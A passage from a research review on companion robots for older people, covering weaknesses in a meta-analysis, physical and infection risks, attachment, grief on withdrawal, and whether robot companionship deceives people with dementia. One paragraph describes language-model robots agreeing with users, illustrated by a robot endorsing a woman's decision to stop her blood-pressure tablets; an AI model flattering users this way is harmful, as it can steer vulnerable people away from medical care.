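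These trials are weak, but the rest of the research is weaker. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023) covers 69 studies of robots in residential care for older people. Only seven were randomised, and of the 64 that gave a sample size, 42 had 25 participants or fewer.

### Errors in the review itself

Kim and Jeon's paper contains several mistakes. It attributes the same difference on an agitation questionnaire, −1.89 points (−5.81 to 2.02), to Chen's Hong Kong trial of Kabochan, a small humanoid robot, in the passage on neuropsychiatric symptoms and to the Australian PARO trial in the passage on agitation. The result belongs to the Australian trial, as Moyle and colleagues' published results show. Kim and Jeon also credit the Spanish trial with an improvement in agitation at follow-up that came from the Norwegian trial, as the table in Loveys and colleagues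 confirms.

If these errors are only in the text, they do not affect the pooled result. But if the calculation also used the Australian numbers in place of Chen's, it counts the largest trial twice and omits Chen's real result. Kim and Jeon's description does not make clear which happened.

The second problem is that Kim and Jeon are inconsistent about which four trials are at high risk of bias. When they describe trial quality, they name the Spanish trial, Jones's analysis of the Australian residents, Feingold-Polak's stroke trial and Marino's autism trial. When they report the results without the high-risk trials, they cite the Spanish trial again, but with Chen's, Pollak's and Karner's. Those four make up the whole cognition pool, so removing them would leave no result for cognition. Yet Kim and Jeon write that the estimates stayed within 0.06 of the originals.

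That statement does not fit their other list either. Of the four trials on it, only the Spanish one is included in any pooled analysis, and removing it changes the average for neuropsychiatric symptoms from 0.44 to 0.54. The most likely explanation is a mix-up in the reference numbers, but the check is still unreliable.

A third weakness is that Kim and Jeon describe no adjustment for the similarity between residents of the same home, although five of the six trials behind the significant result randomised whole homes or units. In the Australian trial, the correlation between residents of the same home was 0.068 on the agitation questionnaire completed by staff. At that correlation, with about 15 residents per home, the 271 people in this comparison provide only about as much information as 140 independent people would. An adjustment would give the large cluster trials less weight, which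 could move the average up or down.

Kim and Jeon also rated certainty unevenly. They lowered the rating for agitation because of inconsistency, although the agitation trials agreed more closely than those for any other outcome (I² = 29%). They did not lower it for social skills, where I² was 75%. Nor did they lower the rating for neuropsychiatric symptoms because of imprecision, although the interval runs from a trivial effect to a large one. A stricter reviewer could rate certainty as low for agitation and very low for neuropsychiatric symptoms.

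Kim and Jeon's conclusion still stands. They decided against recommending routine use because the evidence was weak, and each of these errors makes the only significant result less secure. The errors would undermine the conclusion only if they hid a strong benefit, and other reviews do not find one. For depression, Kim and Jeon's average is 0.20 and Gou and colleagues' is 0.25, although the two reviews pooled no trials in common. The 0.44 for neuropsychiatric symptoms is a rough figure, less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

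### What novelty could do to the estimates

Short trials overstate what people gain from owning a robot because of a novelty effect. *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being* (Jin, Shin and Kim, 2026) found that several studies of older adults reported effects that shrank over time. Trainum and colleagues describe one study in which residents paid less and less attention to a robot but stayed interested in a live dog. Another study in the same review found more interaction with a robot than with a dog.

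In the Australian trial, the residents' extra pleasure faded over the ten weeks, but their extra attention to the seal lasted. On the coders' measure, residents with the working seal looked at it more than others looked at the switched-off one, by 13.8 in the first week, 10.9 in the fifth and 12.3 in the tenth. Novelty seems to wear off at different speeds for different responses.

In the pooled results, novelty matters most for loneliness, mood and behaviour over months. Kim and Jeon suggest that programmes of ten weeks or more had larger effects than shorter ones, which would count against a strong novelty effect. However, all six trials in the neuropsychiatric pool lasted at least ten weeks, so it has no shorter trials for comparison. Two of the six, the Australian and the Spanish, were among the least favourable. Novelty probably contributes less to the pooled estimate than it would to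 the results of a single session, but no trial in the pool can show what effect remains after a year.

### Missing trials

Researchers and journals tend to publish striking results sooner than dull ones, and a review can pool only the results it finds. Reviewers often check whether the small trials in a pool are suspiciously favourable, which would suggest that small unfavourable ones have stayed unpublished. This check needs at least ten trials to work properly. Kim and Jeon never had more than seven in a pool, so they did not run the formal test. Fan and colleagues ran it on four trials of agitation and found signs of publication bias. Correcting for the bias did not change the result significantly, but four trials are too few to put much weight on either finding.

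If two more trials of neuropsychiatric symptoms had found no effect and gone unpublished, and each carried the same weight as an average trial in the pool, including them would lower the average effect from 0.44 to 0.33. Including four such trials would lower it to about 0.26.

Unpublished results can be favourable. For example, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) presented their hospital trial of PARO as a conference abstract titled *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*. Kim and Jeon excluded conference abstracts that lacked full data. They also excluded 46 reports because they were not peer-reviewed, and kept 34.

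Kim and Jeon's review also omits some published trials. Gou and colleagues include five robot trials, with 386 people in total, that Kim and Jeon do not list. One of them, the trial of the robot PIO, came out in April 2025. Kim and Jeon extended their search from December 2024 to April 2026 between the two versions of their review, yet the numbers of studies and people did not change. Beran's 2013 trial of a robot during vaccination is in their reference list but not among their 34 studies, and none of their stated reasons for exclusion obviously fits it. These omissions look careless rather than selective, since the missing trials include both favourable and disappointing results.

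Published trials can also leave out results, as when researchers measure ten outcomes and report only the four that showed a benefit. Kim and Jeon rated all 34 reports as having a low risk of this bias, although they mention elsewhere that several analysed secondary outcomes instead of the main ones registered in advance. Loveys and colleagues found that some trials did not report data for every outcome measured. Researchers can avoid most of this problem with almost no extra effort by registering one main outcome before the trial starts and reporting it whatever the result.

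## Can the robots injure, frighten or mislead people?

Robot trials give even less information about harm than about benefit. An adverse event is any harm that a participant suffers during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Kim and Jeon planned to extract adverse events from each of their 34 reports, but their results do not mention any. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults*, reviewed 11 studies of robots that train older people's movement or thinking, including PARO, Pepper and an exoskeleton. Several of these studies either did not report adverse events or did not separate harm done by the robot from ordinary medical complications. Neither review states how many trials monitored for harm.

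Xu and colleagues warn that missing safety information does not mean that nothing went wrong. Researchers may not have looked for harm because they thought of it too narrowly. According to *Examining outcomes for service users accessing the Breaking Free Online*, the protocol for a trial of computer-based addiction treatment, researchers who test behavioural programmes may assume that adverse events are purely medical, and so unlikely without a drug. A robot trial that made this assumption would record a broken hip but might not record that a resident cried whenever the robot moved.

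A study that states that no harm occurred is more useful than one that does not mention harm. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, a review of machines that support patients while they practise walking, covers 18 studies that reported adverse events and 32 that stated there were none. Those machines are riskier than talking robots because they act on the patient's body, but researchers who test talking robots could also state whether adverse events occurred.

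Even a trial that clearly reports no harms can rule out only common ones. A typical trial gives a robot to about 31 people. If none of them is injured, the true risk of injury could still be as high as 9%. To show that the risk is below 1%, researchers would need to give robots to about 300 people and see no injuries.

Trials also remove some of the danger. In Wilson's exercise study, staff held a safety belt, which nobody would do in an ordinary living room. Everyday use would show the risks better, but according to *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* (Potter, Hawley and colleagues, 2026), few assistive robots for older people are in general use. Xu and colleagues want trials to report near misses, falls, pain, fatigue, skin problems and breakdowns, and to count the people who withdrew because of the robot.

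### Collisions, falls and electrical faults

A robot that moves around by itself can bump into people or trip them. In *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) placed LOVOT, a soft wheeled robot, at staff stations in three Japanese care units for two periods of two weeks. Staff used five-point scales to rate collisions with the robot, falls or accidents it caused, and how unsafe they felt.

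Nobody reported an adverse event, but some ratings were above the bottom of the scale. The median rating for collisions was 1 in the dementia and general units and 3 in the short-stay unit. In the second period, at least a quarter of the short-stay staff also rated falls or accidents 3 or higher. A middle rating could mean a few harmless bumps or no strong view. Short-stay residents were more mobile than the others, so the higher ratings may simply reflect more people moving around in that unit.

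Haba and colleagues acknowledge that LOVOT's sensors do not let it avoid every object, and recommend clearer rules on where it may go, especially where frail residents enter staff areas. Their study can't show how dangerous the robot is to those residents, because all 49 people who rated it were staff, and 44 of them were under 60. Staff can step around a robot 43 cm high more easily than someone with a walking frame can.

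The simplest safeguard is to keep the robot in one place. *Evaluating a Social Robot Reception Service in an Italian Geriatric Hospital* (Amabili, Sgolastra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Pepper and NAO give directions to 200 older visitors. The robots stay plugged in inside a booth, where they can gesture but not move around. Visitors enter one at a time and a researcher stays nearby. This removes most of the collision risk, provided that the power cable does not run where people walk. The results, due in 2027, will not show whether the arrangement is safe for people with dementia, because the study admits only visitors without cognitive impairment. It also excludes people with pacemakers.

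Amabili and colleagues tell visitors not to lean on the robots or do anything that might unbalance them. *Building for speech*, an article on the design of social robots, gives a hypothetical example of the danger. An older patient whom a robot is guiding through a clinic may take its arm, as they would a person's, and could fall because the joints of current robots are too fragile to support them. This mistake is easy to make, and a patient with memory problems may not remember the warning. If a robot for a memory clinic has arms that look able to bear weight, they need to be able to do so.

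Robots can also fall over by themselves, as NAO did in Wilson's study. When González and colleagues left a NAO in people's homes, they programmed it to stay seated with its leg motors off, which reduces heat and wear. They recruited only people who could manage a 5 kg robot, but someone could still drop it on a foot or knock it off a kitchen table.

Moving joints can trap a finger, and batteries and chargers can overheat. Soft covers and weak motors reduce the risk of trapping, and using the maker's own charger and checking the equipment regularly reduce the risk of overheating. Haba and colleagues did not ask staff about trapped fingers or electrical faults. LOVOT's surface is meant to be warm, at 32 to 38°C, and it spent at least eight hours a day on its charger, so staff need to know how warm it normally feels to notice a fault. A battery defect in one robot in ten thousand would almost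 certainly not appear in a trial of 60 people. Recalls and incident reports are more likely to reveal it, so a care home should ask the maker for both before buying.

### Infection carried on fur

A robotic pet that several residents stroke and kiss in one afternoon can carry bacteria between them. Bradwell, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Microbial contamination and efficacy of disinfection procedures of companion robots*, measured the bacteria on eight robots and toys after four care-home residents had each handled every one for five minutes. The researchers pressed a plate of nutrient jelly against the parts that people touch most and counted the bacterial colonies that grew over five days. They took 2.5 colonies per square centimetre as the acceptable limit.

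| Robot or toy | Surface | Colonies per cm² after use | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Petzzz breathing dog | Fur | 19.20 | 0 |
| Furby | Fur and hard plastic | 10.88 | 0.04 |
| Joy for All dog | Fur | 9.60 | 0 |
| Pleo dinosaur | Soft plastic | 4.48 | 0.04 |
| PARO | Antibacterial fur | 3.20 | 0 |
| Knitted hedgehog | Soft yarn | 3.20 | 0.08 |
| Joy for All cat | Fur | 1.92 | 0 |
| MiRo | Hard plastic | 1.08 | 0.64 |

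Six of the eight robots were over the limit after use, and cleaning brought all of them well below it. Cleaning took about six minutes, plus drying time, and involved a disinfectant spray, brushing for the furry robots, and a thorough wipe from head to tail. It also worked when a care worker did it in a second home, where the count on the Joy for All cat fell from 29.44 colonies to none.

The table does not reliably show which robot is cleanest, because each figure comes from one plate. The cat, for example, had 15 times as many colonies in the second home as in the first. MiRo may have stayed cleaner because of its hard shell, or because residents cuddled it less. PARO's antibacterial fur did no better than a knitted hedgehog, though one plate from each is too few to be sure.

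In the second home, the bacteria included *Staphylococcus aureus*. Many healthy people carry it harmlessly, but it can cause serious infections if it gets into the blood. Bradwell and colleagues found contamination, which could plausibly lead to infection, but they did not test for viruses or follow residents to find out whether anyone became ill.

An earlier study tested PARO for nine months on a British hospital ward for people with dementia. The robot's readings stayed below the cleanliness limit, but they measured a chemical found in living cells, which Bradwell and colleagues consider a poor guide to the number of bacteria. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, a review of its use in care settings, reports that staff found the cleaning "long and onerous". PARO's fur is not made to be removed regularly or machine-washed. Cleaning a robot for six minutes after each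 of six residents takes 36 minutes, and a busy care worker may skip some of it.

Bradwell and colleagues recommend that people clean their hands before and after a group session, and that homes keep robots away from anyone with an infection or an open wound. Disinfectants can be flammable, so staff should clean the robot away from residents and let it dry fully. It also makes sense to switch the robot off and unplug it before cleaning.

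Worry about infection can reduce use of the robots. COVID-19 broke out in one of the Japanese units between the two periods with LOVOT. The typical staff member there rated how often they stroked the robot at 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 before the outbreak, and at 1 afterwards. Haba and colleagues suggest that staff may have become less willing to handle a shared object and had more work to do.

### Fear, anger and irritation

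Robots frighten or upset some people, although most recorded cases were mild and short. Some residents refuse PARO, a few in the Australian trial became angry when someone took it away, and fear of Huggable was one reason children dropped out of the Boston trial. According to *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, some adults also seemed embarrassed to interact with the seal, and might feel that staff were treating them like children.

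The safeguard is to stop at the first sign of distress. Amabili and colleagues have a psychologist or physician present to do this, and tell visitors that leaving early will not affect their care. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to ask to stop, so staff have to notice when she turns away or pushes the robot off her lap.

After 48 hours at home with a talking NAO, 14 older adults in a study by González and colleagues gave robots a discomfort score 1.39 points higher than before, on a seven-point scale. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.7 to 2.1, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. But the questionnaire covers the social qualities that people see in robots, so a higher score may mean that robots seemed stranger or more awkward, and not that NAO had upset anyone.

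The same participants' anxiety about robots fell by 0.55 on a six-point scale. In interviews, most described the conversations as comfortable, although one felt silly talking to the robot and found its voice annoying. González and colleagues suggest that participants began with unrealistic hopes, and that people may be more polite in an interview than on a form. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice. Most likely, two days with a simple robot disappointed people but did not harm them.

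The evidence that robots irritate some people by speaking unprompted is stronger. Besides the ElliQ users mentioned earlier, Irfan and colleagues cite people who found robots that speak first rude, intrusive or patronising, or felt that they threatened their independence. Speaking first may also help a withdrawn person who would never start a conversation. The 28 older adults in Irfan and colleagues' workshops in Sweden wanted a robot to talk actively when they were alone and to listen quietly when they had company. A volume control and a setting for how often the robot may speak would partly meet these preferences. González's NAO avoided the problem by staying silent until someone touched its head.

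### Wrong advice and missed emergencies

The scripted robots in the Italian hospital recognise up to 30 destinations and ask visitors to rephrase anything else, so the worst likely mistake is sending someone to the wrong ward. But a prepared sentence can still be wrong for the situation. NAO's follow-up "Okay, tell me about it" suits a complaint about a phone call but is dangerous if someone has just said they want to die and no help follows. González and colleagues raise this risk, noting that a person who heard a serious disclosure could call for emergency help.

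A robot that runs on a language model can respond to what the user said, but its designers cannot check every reply in advance. Irfan's tests of GPT-3.5 are direct evidence of confusion, though not of injury. The risk also depends on what people ask. Participants in the Swedish workshops wanted a robot to explain a doctor's diagnosis and recommend ways to help, and a wrong answer to such a request could do far more damage than a wrong answer about the weather.

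Research on chatbots provides only indirect evidence about robots. Irfan and colleagues cite a study of people using ChatGPT for mental wellbeing support, who saw harmful content as one of the main problems. A robot could be worse, because its user hears the advice once and cannot reread it. Someone with memory problems may remember the suggestion but forget the warning. A robot's physical presence might also make bad advice more persuasive, although users of the robot Botson trusted it no more than a voice-only assistant. Participants' trust in advice from robots fell by one point after two days with NAO, which gave no advice, and this lower trust offers some protection against bad advice.

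Language models also tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on ratings from people, who often prefer agreement. Suppose a woman tells her companion robot that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because they make her dizzy. A sympathetic reply that her decision makes sense would please her, but might stop her from phoning the doctor. Chatbots are known to make this kind of mistake. Companion robots could plausibly cause the same harm, and it could build up because the same person may talk to the robot every day for years.

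To respond to an emergency, a robot has to hear the words correctly, recognise the danger and reach someone who can help. Speech recognition can get the words wrong. Nursing assistants interviewed for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* doubted that a robot would recognise danger. One asked how a robot would tell a resident in pain from one who was in a bad mood and wanted attention. Another described a man who says "sit down" when he wants to stand up. They were describing fears about care robots in general, including machines that dress people, not accidents that had happened.

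The third step conflicts with privacy. González's robot had no internet connection, so it could not call anyone. But 11 of the 14 participants said that recording would have made them engage with it differently, and several said they spoke openly because nothing they said left the room. Connecting a robot to a nurse or relative might therefore help catch more emergencies, but it might also make people less likely to tell the robot about them.

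Makers could safely test how well a robot handles a crisis by playing it 100 recordings of older people describing chest pain, a fall or suicidal thoughts, and counting how often it gives a safe reply and alerts someone. Even if it succeeded every time, it might still miss up to about 3% of such emergencies. The maker would need to repeat the test after each software update.

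## Do users come to depend on the robot, and are they deceived?

A companion robot that works as intended becomes part of its user's daily life. Users may then grieve when it is gone, get out of the habit of doing things it now does for them, or see less of other people. They may also love it because they believe something false about it.

### Attachment, dependence, reliance and replacement

Someone attached to a robot is fond of that particular one, wants to keep it and would be sad to lose it. People also grow attached to cars and teddy bears, usually without harm. Someone emotionally dependent on a robot also relies on it to manage distress, and either loses control over how much they use it or stops turning to other support.

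Users who rely on a robot for practical tasks may lose skills and habits. After a year of reminders from a robot, for example, someone may no longer remember to take her tablets without being reminded. A robot can also replace human contact, even if the user feels nothing for it. A son who knows that a robot chats to his mother every morning may phone her less often.

| Effect | How to measure it | Do robot trials measure it? |
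|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Questions about this particular robot, asked again after it has gone | Rarely, and in small studies |
| Emotional dependence | Questions about distress when the robot is unavailable and difficulty stopping | No trial described here did so |
| Practical reliance | The same task without the robot, before and after months of use | No trial described here did so |
| Replacement of human contact | A count of visits, calls and staff conversations, set against a comparison group | Occasionally, over weeks |

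None of the seven outcomes that Kim and Jeon pooled covers these effects. Practical reliance has the least evidence. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, argue that nursing-home residents who get a robot to help with simple tasks, such as turning on a light, could lose mental stimulation and, gradually, autonomy. This is plausible, but they offer no data. A coaching robot should have the opposite effect, since it gets the person to do more. Researchers could test whether people come to rely on a robot's medication reminders by switching it off for a fortnight and counting the tablets they take. A person with severe memory loss may have no habit left to lose, and the main danger for her is that the robot breaks down.

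### Four weeks with Pepper

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct study of attachment and deception. Residents of two British retirement villages met Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, eight times over four weeks. Each time, Pepper talked for five to eight minutes about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds and asked simple questions, while an experimenter out of sight triggered each step. The analysis covers 14 people aged 61 to 90.

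Pepper behaved either neutrally or emotively, speaking higher and faster for happy remarks, lower and slower for sad ones, and moving its head and arms to match. Ten people had four sessions with each behaviour, and another four had only the neutral robot. Van Maris and colleagues treat the emotive behaviour as a mild form of deception because Pepper has no emotions to express. They reasoned that people deceived by it would rate the robot as more intelligent, or as more of a social being.

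The ten people rated Pepper similarly after both manners. They saw it as more of a social presence than did the four who met only the neutral robot (p = 0.046), but this was one of 13 scales, so the difference could easily be chance. Asking people whether they thought Pepper could feel sad would have been simpler and more direct.

At the end, the researchers defined emotional deception and asked the 14 participants whether Pepper had deceived them in this way. Three said yes, but all three found it acceptable because they thought a more machine-like robot would have been unpleasant. Most of the others saw Pepper as a machine or a tool.

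Participants rated nine statements about attachment, adapted from a questionnaire about consumer products. Five scored low, seven medium and two high, and the scores did not rise over the four weeks. The two high scorers were already strongly attached after four sessions, or about half an hour with the robot. Four people said they would miss Pepper (the paper's discussion gives 36%, which would be five), yet two of them had scored low on attachment. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that they would miss the occasion more than the robot.

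People who saw Pepper as more humanlike were more attached to it (correlation 0.66). Some weaker correlations in the same paper look significant only because the calculation seems to count some participants twice. For example, a correlation of 0.42 among 14 people has a p value of about 0.14, not the published 0.04.

Thirteen of the 14 participants had a partner and said they were not lonely, and each spent about an hour with Pepper in total. The study is therefore mildly reassuring about contented people who occasionally use a robot, but it provides little evidence about a widow who talks to one 30 times a day.

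### When the robot goes

Withdrawal means taking the robot away from its user, because a study ends, a contract lapses or the maker closes. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers placed 20 telepresence robots in five care homes in British Columbia, Canada (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026, *Living with a robot at home*). Relatives used them to visit residents with dementia by video. One daughter visited her mother this way every day, speaking Cantonese and leading her through simple exercises.

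After the telepresence robots were gone, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left. I liked seeing people through him." The resident had lost a "friend" and also the contact with people that these robots are meant to provide. Another resident had also enjoyed the video visits but did not mind losing them, because he was used to the telephone by his bed. His reaction suggests that lost contact explains much of the distress, and that a care home can prevent some of it by setting up another way to keep in touch. Hung and colleagues do not count how many residents grieved.

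The Australian and Norwegian trials of PARO, the robotic seal, also measured mood after the sessions ended, and the averages showed no sign of lasting grief. But those residents had spent an hour a week or less with the seal, and one person could have been badly upset without noticeably changing the average.

Children's attachment can outlast their use of the robot. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 Canadian families who four years earlier had bought Luka, a small robot that reads picture books aloud. The children were now 7 to 10 and had outgrown the books, but 18 families still had the robot. Twelve families described an emotional bond with it. Ten children said it might have feelings or get lonely, usually with an embarrassed laugh. When one family let the battery run flat, their nine-year-old son cried, "He's dead! We killed him!", and calmed down once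 the robot restarted.

Use of Luka had dropped sharply after the first year, and parents compared the robot to a baby book or an old blanket, so keeping it is not a sign of dependence. One parent said that discarding it would feel like throwing away a gift. Zhao and McEwen did not ask whether the families had also kept other expensive toys, but their interviews do show that usage logs are a poor guide to whether a child will miss a robot.

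Families could at least choose when to part with Luka. Makers have taken that choice away from other owners:

- **AIBO.** Sony stopped making its original robotic dog in 2006 and repairing it in 2014. Owners in Japan held funerals for dogs that no longer worked.
- **Jibo.** This tabletop robot for families depended on its maker's servers. In 2019, after the company had failed, the robot itself told owners that the servers would soon close, and thanked them for having it around.
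- **Moxie.** Embodied, an American company, sold this robot as a companion for children, at about $800. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed, and that Moxie would stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and later released software that let technically skilled owners keep the robot running.

A robot that needs its maker's servers can stop working in every home on the same day, whereas the old robotic dogs failed one at a time over years. No study has followed the owners of these server-dependent robots to measure how they coped.

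The closest evidence comes from companion software rather than robots. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of people who used AI companions, most often the chatbot Replika. When a companion changed or disappeared, some users reported crying, anxiety and insomnia, and some described the event as a death or a murder by the developers. An update could cause this distress because the companion no longer seemed to be the same character. Some users rebuilt their companion on another platform from saved conversations, and others spent more time with people.

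These accounts come largely from interviews and online forums, where people who weren't upset by the change have little reason to post. The reports of anxiety and withdrawal are not based on clinical diagnoses, and Alcívar Ponce and colleagues do not claim that the loss caused lasting illness. The review also did not cover robots. But if a companion robot runs on an online language model, its personality can change overnight in the same way, and its owner may be 85 and unable to move it to another service. Other people may also fail to recognise this kind of grief. For example, a nurse who thinks of the robot as a gadget may not connect a resident's low mood with its removal.

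### Why loneliness and dependence go together

In a survey from November 2026, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang questioned 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Of these, 168 had used a chatbot for company or reassurance in the previous three months. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, these users scored 1.18 points lower than non-users after adjustment for age, health, income and similar factors. The gap was larger among people with fewer friends and relatives to turn to.

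Among the 168 users, however, those who depended more on the AI were lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence with four statements, each rated from 1 to 5, about relying on the AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when it is unavailable, finding it hard to stop using it, and struggling to manage emotions without it. Each extra point on the average rating was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher. Taken at face value, this means a user who scored about 4.3 on dependence would be as lonely as a non-user. Loneliness had no clear link with how often people used the AI.

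The two results are compatible, because one compares users with non-users and the other compares users with each other. Neither shows what caused what, since the survey measured everything once. Chatting with the AI may have made people less lonely. But people who found no comfort in it had probably stopped, and anyone who stopped more than three months earlier counted as a non-user. Their departure would make the remaining users look less lonely even if the AI had helped nobody.

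The link between dependence and loneliness also has several possible explanations. Lonely people may rely more on the AI, and relying on it may crowd out friends and make them lonelier. Depression, which the survey did not measure, could increase both. The scale also partly measures how often someone is distressed, because a person who is seldom upset has little reason to agree that she relies on AI to calm down, and distressed people tend to be lonelier.

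To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some people access at random, as the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo did, and then measure loneliness and dependence repeatedly. Chen and colleagues also say their dependence scale still needs proper testing. Even so, researchers could add four such questions to a robot trial with almost no extra effort and learn something that current trials miss.

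### Does the robot take the place of people?

In the Tokyo trial, having the robot did not significantly change how often people saw or phoned friends and family. This is the best evidence against robots replacing human contact, although relatives may take longer than four weeks to change their habits. The evidence from care homes is mixed. PARO seemed to bring residents together in the Norwegian group sessions, but it seemed to replace some conversation with staff in the Japanese one-to-one sessions.

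Some relatives hope that a robot will free them from constant caregiving. Su, Chen and Karjalainen (2026), in *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, interviewed 15 caregivers in China. One woman said that her mother, who has severe cognitive impairment, greets a robot every morning and confides in it, which leaves the daughter more time for other tasks. Another had hoped that a robot would spare her from being with her father constantly, but it misunderstood him so often that she or her own daughter had to stay nearby. A robot with better speech recognition might let them leave the room.

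A parent does not necessarily lose out when a robot frees an hour of a carer's time, because an exhausted daughter who sleeps for that hour may be better company afterwards. Trials should therefore record what carers do with the time as well as how often they visit. Hung and colleagues mention that video visits may in some cases have reduced visits in person, but give no numbers.

People's stated intentions are also a weak guide. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 only children living in Europe, most of whose parents were in China. The interviewees valued their relationship with their parents above anything technology could provide. But they lived thousands of kilometres away, so without a robot, many of their parents may be alone on an ordinary day.

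### The argument that robot companionship rests on a delusion

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic case against robot companions in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002).

1. Much of the value of a pet's company lies in the relationship with a creature that has feelings of its own.
2. A robotic dog has no feelings, so that relationship does not exist.
3. An owner who gains this kind of benefit must therefore be deluding herself about what the robot is.
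4. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately. The owner fails in that duty, and companies that design robots to encourage the delusion act wrongly.

Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), on aged care, argues that people want to be loved and cared for, not merely to feel that they are. A robot that makes a resident happier could therefore still leave her worse off, if her happiness depends on the mistaken belief that it cares about her. The Sparrows also expected care providers under financial pressure to replace staff with robots, reducing human contact for people who already have little.

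Amanda and Noel Sharkey, British researchers in robotics and its ethics, took a less absolute view in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They worried that robots could reduce human contact, make older people feel like objects, and treat adults like children by encouraging them to play with what look like toys. But they thought these risks should be weighed against the benefits, and accepted that a robot could give isolated people more to talk about with others.

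The most direct reply to Sparrow is to reject the third step of his argument, because people can take comfort in a robot without any false belief, as they can in hugging a pillow. The healthy young adults who felt less pain while stroking PARO had no reason to think it was alive, and 11 of van Maris's 14 participants did not feel deceived. Sparrow can answer that this is the comfort of a soft object, which he need not oppose, rather than the comfort of being loved. The strength of his objection then depends on what people get from a particular robot. It is weak against a robot seal that helps someone cope with pain, but much stronger against a talking robot that tells a lonely man it missed him.

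Another reply is that people often know they are pretending. A reader cries over a character in a novel without believing that she exists, and the children who laughed as they said Luka might be lonely were doing something similar. The philosopher Russell Blackford argued partly along these lines in his 2012 reply to Sparrow, saying that a little self-indulgence of this kind can be harmless. But pretence is play only if the person can step out of it, and it is less innocent when a company earns a monthly fee from it.

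Defenders also say that robots can prompt contact between people, as in the Norwegian groups, or when parents joined in with Huggable, the robotic bear, in a Boston hospital. If a robot's main effect is to start a conversation between neighbours, it hardly matters whether the robot loves anyone. This defence depends on how people use the robot, so it applies when a nurse passes a robotic seal around a lounge, but not when the nurse leaves it with a resident in order to go elsewhere.

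### A resident who believes the seal is alive

Suppose a woman with dementia strokes PARO, believes it is a living animal and worries that it is hungry. The first two replies fail in her case, because she does hold a false belief and she cannot step out of the game when she doesn't know it is one.

Scholars disagree about what counts as deception by a robot, and *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rival definitions. Some philosophers hold that a robot deceives whenever its design suggests feelings it does not have, as a purring robotic cat's does. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count it as deception only when the design misleads someone into taking the robot for a real person or animal, so the woman with the seal is deceived under both definitions.

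Sparrow's duty to see the world accurately can hardly apply to someone whose dementia has taken away her ability to fulfil it. The responsibility passes to the people who give her the seal, so what they tell her matters. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies involving 558 people with dementia, and only seven described how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. Four called it a robot, two left its nature open, and one introduced it much like a human baby. Thirteen studies reported what facilitators said during sessions. In eight, facilitators explained plainly that it was a robot, and in five they kept up the illusion, for instance by saying that the robot loved the person. Some studies did both. None of the 26 reported telling participants the truth afterwards.

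Care staff face similar choices without robots. When a resident asks for a husband who died years ago, correcting her can make her grieve again every day. Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, prefers distraction to going along with a mistaken belief, and would allow outright lies only as a last resort to prevent serious harm. By that ranking, staff can easily defend letting the woman stroke the seal and talking to her about the seals she once saw. Telling her that it loves her and will be sad if she leaves is harder to defend, because a true sentence would usually comfort her too.

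Su's interviews include a harder case. A man with severe cognitive impairment used to wander off every day looking for his dead wife. His daughter now has a robot that shows a customised image of his wife, and she says its video activities distract him and he no longer leaves home. She would pay for images of his old friends too. The benefit is large, because wandering can kill. But someone who knows him created this illusion specifically for him, based on the relationship he misses most. It is unclear from the interviews whether he believes the image is his wife. If he does, it would be worth trying the same activities without her face, because they may still distract him.

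Consent is a related problem, because a person who thinks the seal is an animal has not agreed to the company of a machine. Her relatives can say what she would have wanted, but her earlier and present wishes may conflict. For example, a retired engineer who despised gadgets may now enjoy a robotic cat. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the values a person held before dementia should keep their authority, while Dresser replied that carers should give more weight to the person's present interests. Dresser's view seems the better guide for something as mild as fifteen minutes with a robotic cat. If the man clearly enjoys it and can push it away, his old opinion of gadgets is a weak reason to deprive him of it. His earlier views should count for more if the robot is meant to replace his visitors.

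Relatives are not always careful about consent, either. A few of the only children whom Tian and colleagues interviewed said they would secretly install monitoring equipment if a parent had dementia or was severely ill. The next section covers consent to recording, but staff also need to ask residents at each session whether they want to interact with the robot, because a resident who agreed on Monday may not remember it on Wednesday.

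### Honesty, limits and planned endings

Researchers have proposed plenty of safeguards, but none of the studies described here compared users who had a safeguard with users who did not.

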